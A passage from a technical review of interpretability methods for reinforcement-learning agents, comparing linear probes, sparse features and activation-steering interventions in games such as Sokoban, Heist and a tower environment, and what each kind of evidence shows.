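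On 10,000 held-out samples, features with at least 80% precision together covered 79% of the choices of a given shape and all choices of a given bucket. But when any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51% of the time, because each feature added its own false positives. Tan and colleagues also trained the dictionary partly to predict the agent's choices, which makes it less surprising that features matched them. They did not test raw neurons, so it is unclear whether a dictionary is needed to read an agent of this size.

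Dictionaries do not always help in larger models either. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which dictionary features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines at detecting concepts. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that a robot policy's features may not separate cleanly, since a policy can succeed at a task without having learned it in a general way. A dictionary may therefore add little to detection when there are enough labels to train a linear probe. It is more useful for finding separate units that a person can name.

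### Few labels or cheap ones

None of these studies built a readout from a handful of labelled examples.

| Study | Agent and readout | Labelled data | Source of labels | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | AlphaZero, linear probes | 50,363–100,000 positions per concept | Chess programs | Over 75% of variation in Stockfish's score |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | Small-board chess, linear probes | 500,000 positions per concept | Chess program | Plotted only; check hard to read on the 4 × 5 board |
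| Jiang and colleagues | LunarLander and blackjack, formulas for neurons | 10,000 states | Game variables | Not given |
| Tan and colleagues | Shape-sorting agent, sparse features | 10,000 samples for scoring | The agent's own moves | 79% of shape choices and 100% of bucket choices covered, with false alarms |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, October | π0.5, linear probe | 300 simulated and 360 real recordings | Elapsed time | 83% of variation in simulation |
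| Ahmed and colleagues | Three robot policies, sparse features | Every frame used for naming; 41 attempts on the real robot | Simulators, sensors and image models | Names at least 90% precise |

The real-robot experiments used the fewest recordings, but each recording supplied many labelled frames. Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule cannot work with five labels, because it requires a feature to be on at least 50 times, with the concept present at least 45 of those times. The evidence that a concept can be read from a reinforcement-learning agent with five labels therefore still comes from the maze experiments.

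Labelling examples with little effort requires a program that can recognise the concept. Hammersborg and Strümke point out that writing one may be difficult for large and complex problems. The progress probe's training labels came from a clock, but to evaluate the probe, Bhardwaj and colleagues had to mark by hand the moment at which each of 360 failed runs went wrong.

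## Does a working detector show that the agent uses the concept?

A detector for level doors can be right about most new pictures by responding to something that usually accompanies doors, such as the agent walking forward. Well-chosen test pictures can expose this. Even if the detector does respond to the doors themselves, the agent may choose its actions without using that information. Testing whether the agent uses it requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations.

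### Probes that never saw the concept

A feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it helps to predict the concept, but the concept can also occur without it. Grass is a good predictor of horses in photographs, but a horse on a beach is still a horse. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much linear probes depend on such features. They used the photograph classifier ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, including cars, dogs and buildings, and did the following for each:

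1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on more pictures without the object until it has wrongly reported the object in 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe that treats these 50 false positives as its positive examples and uses the same negatives as before.
4. Test both probes on 100 new pictures with the object and 100 without it.

The second probe for "horse" therefore had no horses in its training set. Across the 148 objects, the second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The directions of an object's two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

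This probably overstates the role of backgrounds. Some of the false positives for "horse" may be cows, and a probe trained on cows can detect horses by their legs and bodies. The first probe also selected the second one's positives, so their directions were likely to be somewhat similar anyway.

A more direct test keeps the object and replaces everything around it with a random picture that doesn't contain the object. Guessing would be right half the time.

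| Probe, trained on 50 positives and 50 negatives | Ordinary pictures | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% | 55% |
| Difference of means | 80% | 54% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63% | 59% |
| Logistic regression, ignoring position | 85% | 57% |
| Trained on object outlines, ignoring position | 73% | 61% |

Pasted objects look unnatural, which could account for part of the drop. The probes had also captured something of the concept, since a small step along the "dog" direction raised ResNet50's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most unrelated categories. But a probe with 83% accuracy on ordinary pictures can still rely heavily on the scenery.

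### Remedies and more data

The outline probes in the table learn from a mask that marks where the object is, so that their evidence comes from that part of the picture. The probes that ignore position add up each filter's responses over the whole picture, which leaves them fewer weights to fit to coincidences. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried subtracting the misleading direction. If v is the ordinary probe's direction and u is the direction of the probe trained on false positives, both with a length of 1, the corrected direction is

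v − (u · v)u

For "car", this visibly reduced the response to roads and vegetation. Maps of which parts of a picture contributed to a probe's score showed that several probes for "building" depended on the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

They repeated the tests with between 10 and 250 training examples. Logistic regression and the outline probes kept improving as examples were added. The difference of means was accurate with few examples but didn't improve with more. If a spurious feature appears in 99 of 100 positives, the one exception hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that exception. FCM's counts have the same weakness. If a pair responds to scenery, one example without the usual scenery lowers its count only from 5 to 4.

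Outlines and position help little with the tower agent, because the numbers in its encoding have no locations attached. Outlines and position could be used in its convolutional layers, but for FCM as Clay and colleagues applied it, the practical remedy is to choose better pictures.

### Level doors, walking forward and lighting

Clay and colleagues plotted 8,400 of the agent's encodings in two dimensions, using a method that places similar encodings close together. Pictures of level doors formed a distinct group, but so did pictures in which the agent took one of its most common combinations of actions. Grouping by action is expected because the network computes the action from the encoding, but it means that a door detector could respond to the action instead of the door. Suppose the agent walks forward in 80% of pictures with a level door and 40% of pictures without one. A detector that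 recognised only walking forward would then be right 70% of the time in a balanced test for level doors.

Lighting is less of a concern because the tower sets it at random for each room. Five examples from five rooms, each equally likely to be bright or dark, would all have the same lighting about 6% of the time. FCM might then build a lighting detector, but its accuracy would be close to 50% on test pictures from many rooms. A detector for walking forward is harder to rule out this way because walking forward is correlated with level doors in the test pictures too.

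A researcher could distinguish a detector of level doors from a detector of walking forward by sorting the test pictures into four groups, based on whether the picture has a level door and whether walking forward is the network's most probable action. The second label takes no human effort, because the network outputs its action probabilities. With 50 pictures in each group, a detector of walking forward would be right about the door in two groups and wrong in the other two, so its accuracy would be 50%.

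If level doors nearly always make the network favour walking forward, there may be hardly any pictures that show a level door when it favours another action. Corridors would still supply plenty of pictures in which the agent walks forward with no level door in view, and false alarms on those would be enough to expose the problem. Clay and colleagues' test already partly checks for this, because its negatives show green doors, orbs and keys, and the agent may have been walking towards some of them.

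Someone who can edit the simulator could also render the same view twice, once with a level door and once with a green door or a bare wall in its place. The two pictures would have the same lighting, theme and camera angle, and a detector that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about one.

A readout can look better than it is when tested on the agent's own play, because the agent visits some situations much more often than others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests whether agents trained by reward encode the hidden state of small artificial environments. On the agents' own play, probes failed to recover the state in 106 environments. On random play, they failed in ten more, although the agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average. Adding frames from random play, or from a different agent, would be a sensible precaution in the tower too.

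### Readable but unused

Even if a detector passes such tests, the agent may not use the concept it detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports clear examples from image networks that count objects. These networks split a picture into patches and keep a list of activations for each patch. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the patches that showed the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another picture did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count there.

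The directions a probe finds can also be poor guides to what a network uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could read a maze-solving network's path from its activations, but that the directions they found had no special causal role. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a study of true and deceptive statements, reports that many of the features that a probe gave weight to seemed to be by-products rather than causes of the behaviour.

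The tower agent's network could hold information that doesn't affect its actions, because it outputs an estimate of future reward as well as action probabilities. Training needs this estimate, but the finished agent doesn't. If the estimate uses the same encoding as the action probabilities, level doors could be easy to detect there because surprises tend to follow them, even if the doors make no difference to the agent's next step.

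### Reading plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of whether a reinforcement-learning agent uses the concepts that detectors find in it. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. It can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

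The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and runs all three layers three times before each move. Bush and colleagues labelled every square with two concepts, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or never. Because these concepts concern the future, software could add the labels only after each game ended. The 3,000 training games contained about 107,000 positions, or 6.8 million labelled squares per concept.

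The probes were small, with 160 weights each for the 32 activations and five answers. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw description of each square. The baseline probes had an average F1 over the five answers of 0.23 for the agent's moves and 0.25 for the box pushes, compared with 0.86 and 0.93 for probes on the second layer's activations. When the probes also used the eight surrounding squares, the baseline scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, and the scores on the activations rose only slightly, to 0.89 and 0.95.

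The baselines show that the probes were not just copying the answer from the observation. A larger model might still be able to predict the agent's route from the whole board, which is why the interventions matter.

### Changing the plan

To change the agent's plan for a square, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for the desired answer, w, to that square's activations, g:

g′ = g + w

They designed 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. Without intervention, it takes the short one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares along the short path. They also added the vector for a direction to the first square of the long path until the agent had stepped onto it. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long path. Another 200 levels had a short and a long route for a box instead. For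 comparison, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar length.

| Planned concept | Layer | Probe's average F1 | Long route with probe vectors | Long route with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's moves | 1 | 0.80 | 95% | 34% |
| Agent's moves | 2 | 0.86 | 90% | 30% |
| Agent's moves | 3 | 0.85 | 99% | 28% |
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.87 | 56% | 32% |
| Box pushes | 2 | 0.93 | 73% | 31% |
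| Box pushes | 3 | 0.87 | 81% | 4% |

The random vectors are an essential control. They sent the agent along the long path about 30% of the time, so a success rate near 30% would have shown little. Results also varied widely between random vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's moves.

The table also shows that the best layer for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing behaviour. Box pushes were easiest to read in the second layer, but interventions worked better in the third. The first and third layers were equally easy to read, but interventions succeeded 56% of the time in the first and 81% in the third.

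A third set of 200 levels makes it less likely that steering sends the agent along worse routes merely by disrupting its better plan. In these levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent failed all of them unless the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving. Waiting gave the network extra passes through its layers, during which the plan read by the probes became more accurate. Adding probe vectors let the agent solve levels without the wait, which disruption alone would be unlikely to do. In the second layer, however, the vectors for box pushes did no better than random ones on these levels.

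Success also depended on the intervention's strength. Vectors scaled down too far had little effect, and those scaled up too far worked less well, probably because they produced activations that never occur in normal play.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the plan in the raw activations of another agent of the same design. They call one activation, taken across all the squares of the board, a channel. Of the 96 channels, 59 held parts of the plan, such as "a box will move right from here". Erasing what these 59 channels remembered from the previous step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37.

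They also tried to make the agent choose a different move in 10,000 positions. Using a probe for box movements worked 83% of the time, but using a probe for the agent's own movements worked only 21% of the time. Using the raw channels for the agent's movements worked 53% of the time, and using the channels that hold the next action worked at least 99% of the time. The low scores for the agent's own movements are partly due to the test, which included all positions even though the agent's planned path matters only when it isn't pushing a box.

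### Accurate probes that failed to steer

Results from another game show why the Sokoban baselines were necessary. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game of gathering, crafting and fighting. Linear probes on the agent's activations accurately predicted which of several goals it would pursue, but so did probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and possessions often make the next sensible action obvious. Adding the activation probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

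A failed intervention is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't use a concept. The vector may be too weak, the probe may have found only part of the representation, or the agent may use the information in a form that a single direction can't capture. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws no conclusion either way from an attempt to steer a language model's answers, because the steering method failed a check set in advance. In Craftax, the failure is more informative because the probes also had no advantage over the raw observation. Even so, copying in a small fraction of the weights from versions trained on other goals could redirect the agent, so something in the network distinguished between goals.

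### Blue, green and red keys

In the game Heist, the player searches a maze for up to three keys, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The player must collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red. Researchers trained a small convolutional agent on this game for about 800 million steps and found that a linear probe on one of the middle layers identified the object the agent had to reach next with 99% accuracy.

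They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm, so it could go directly to any of them. It went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in a later convolutional layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it went to the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze.

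Raising all the activations may have made the maze look like a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone, rather than switching on a "green key" concept. In other experiments, the same channels responded to all the objects, at different levels. Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go, and they faded as it collected each object. This interpretation doesn't explain why lowering the activations led the agent to the red key.

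The researchers also set the activations in some arms of the maze to zero. The agent then avoided those arms, whichever object lay there, and went to the unchanged arm. This is stronger evidence than the result with large offsets, which pushed the activations outside their usual range, because zero is a normal value for them. It suggests that the agent's choice depended more on which places were marked as unfinished than on which key lay where.

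*Cheese vector paper* describes a different single-goal maze agent with eleven channels that tracked the location of its goal, so we can't infer how one agent encodes its targets from how another does. FCM might work on channels like those, but it would probably struggle with the Heist agent, where the objects differed mainly in activation strength.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Conclusion it supports |
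|---|---|
| The detector is accurate on ordinary test pictures | The encoding contains the concept or something that accompanies it |
| It stays accurate when the accompanying features vary independently of the concept | The encoding distinguishes the concept from those features |
| It does much better than the same readout on the raw observation | The network has made the concept easier to read |
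| Changing the activations it reads alters behaviour as predicted, and random changes do not | The agent's behaviour depends on those activations |
| Changing them has no effect | Little, unless the same method has worked on something the agent is known to use |

Many uses of a detector don't require the agent to use the concept. Someone who wants to find every level door in a long recording needs correct reports, and it doesn't matter why the encoding contains the information. For example, *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to predict when an agent is about to need its memory and bases a memory controller on the results, but describes its claims as "predictive rather than causal".

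Spurious features can be harmless in a search of recordings, as long as they accompany the concept in those recordings. They become a problem when someone applies the detector to a new visual theme or a different agent. Whether the agent uses the concept matters when someone wants to explain why the agent went through a door, or to stop it from doing so.

How often a detector reports a concept doesn't measure how important the concept is to the agent either. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that has to choose its moves through a set of learned concepts, and an experiment that replaced those moves with random legal ones whenever a given concept was active. The agent's win rate fell by 9 percentage points when this was done for the most common concept, active in 33% of positions, but by 48 points for another concept that was active in only 15%.

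### The missing intervention on the tower agent

Clay and colleagues did not intervene on their agent, so FCM's good results on doors do not show that the agent uses what FCM detects. As a next step, they proposed giving the extracted concepts back to the agent to help it make decisions. That could show the concepts are helpful, but not that the agent was already using them.

An intervention would be fairly simple, because the encoding is the last hidden layer before the choice of action. In pictures without a level door, a researcher could set the neurons in FCM's pattern for level doors to the values they typically take when one is in view, and do the reverse in pictures with a level door. The researcher could then recompute the action probabilities and compare their shift with the shift caused by equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons. If the three walking options were equally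 likely at first and the intervention raised the network's score for walking forward by 1, the probability of walking forward would rise from 33% to e/(e + 2), or 58%.

A pattern that tracked only walking forward would also pass this test, because activating it would make the agent walk forward even if the pattern had nothing to do with doors. The intervention is therefore worth doing only with a detector that does not fire when the agent walks down an empty corridor.
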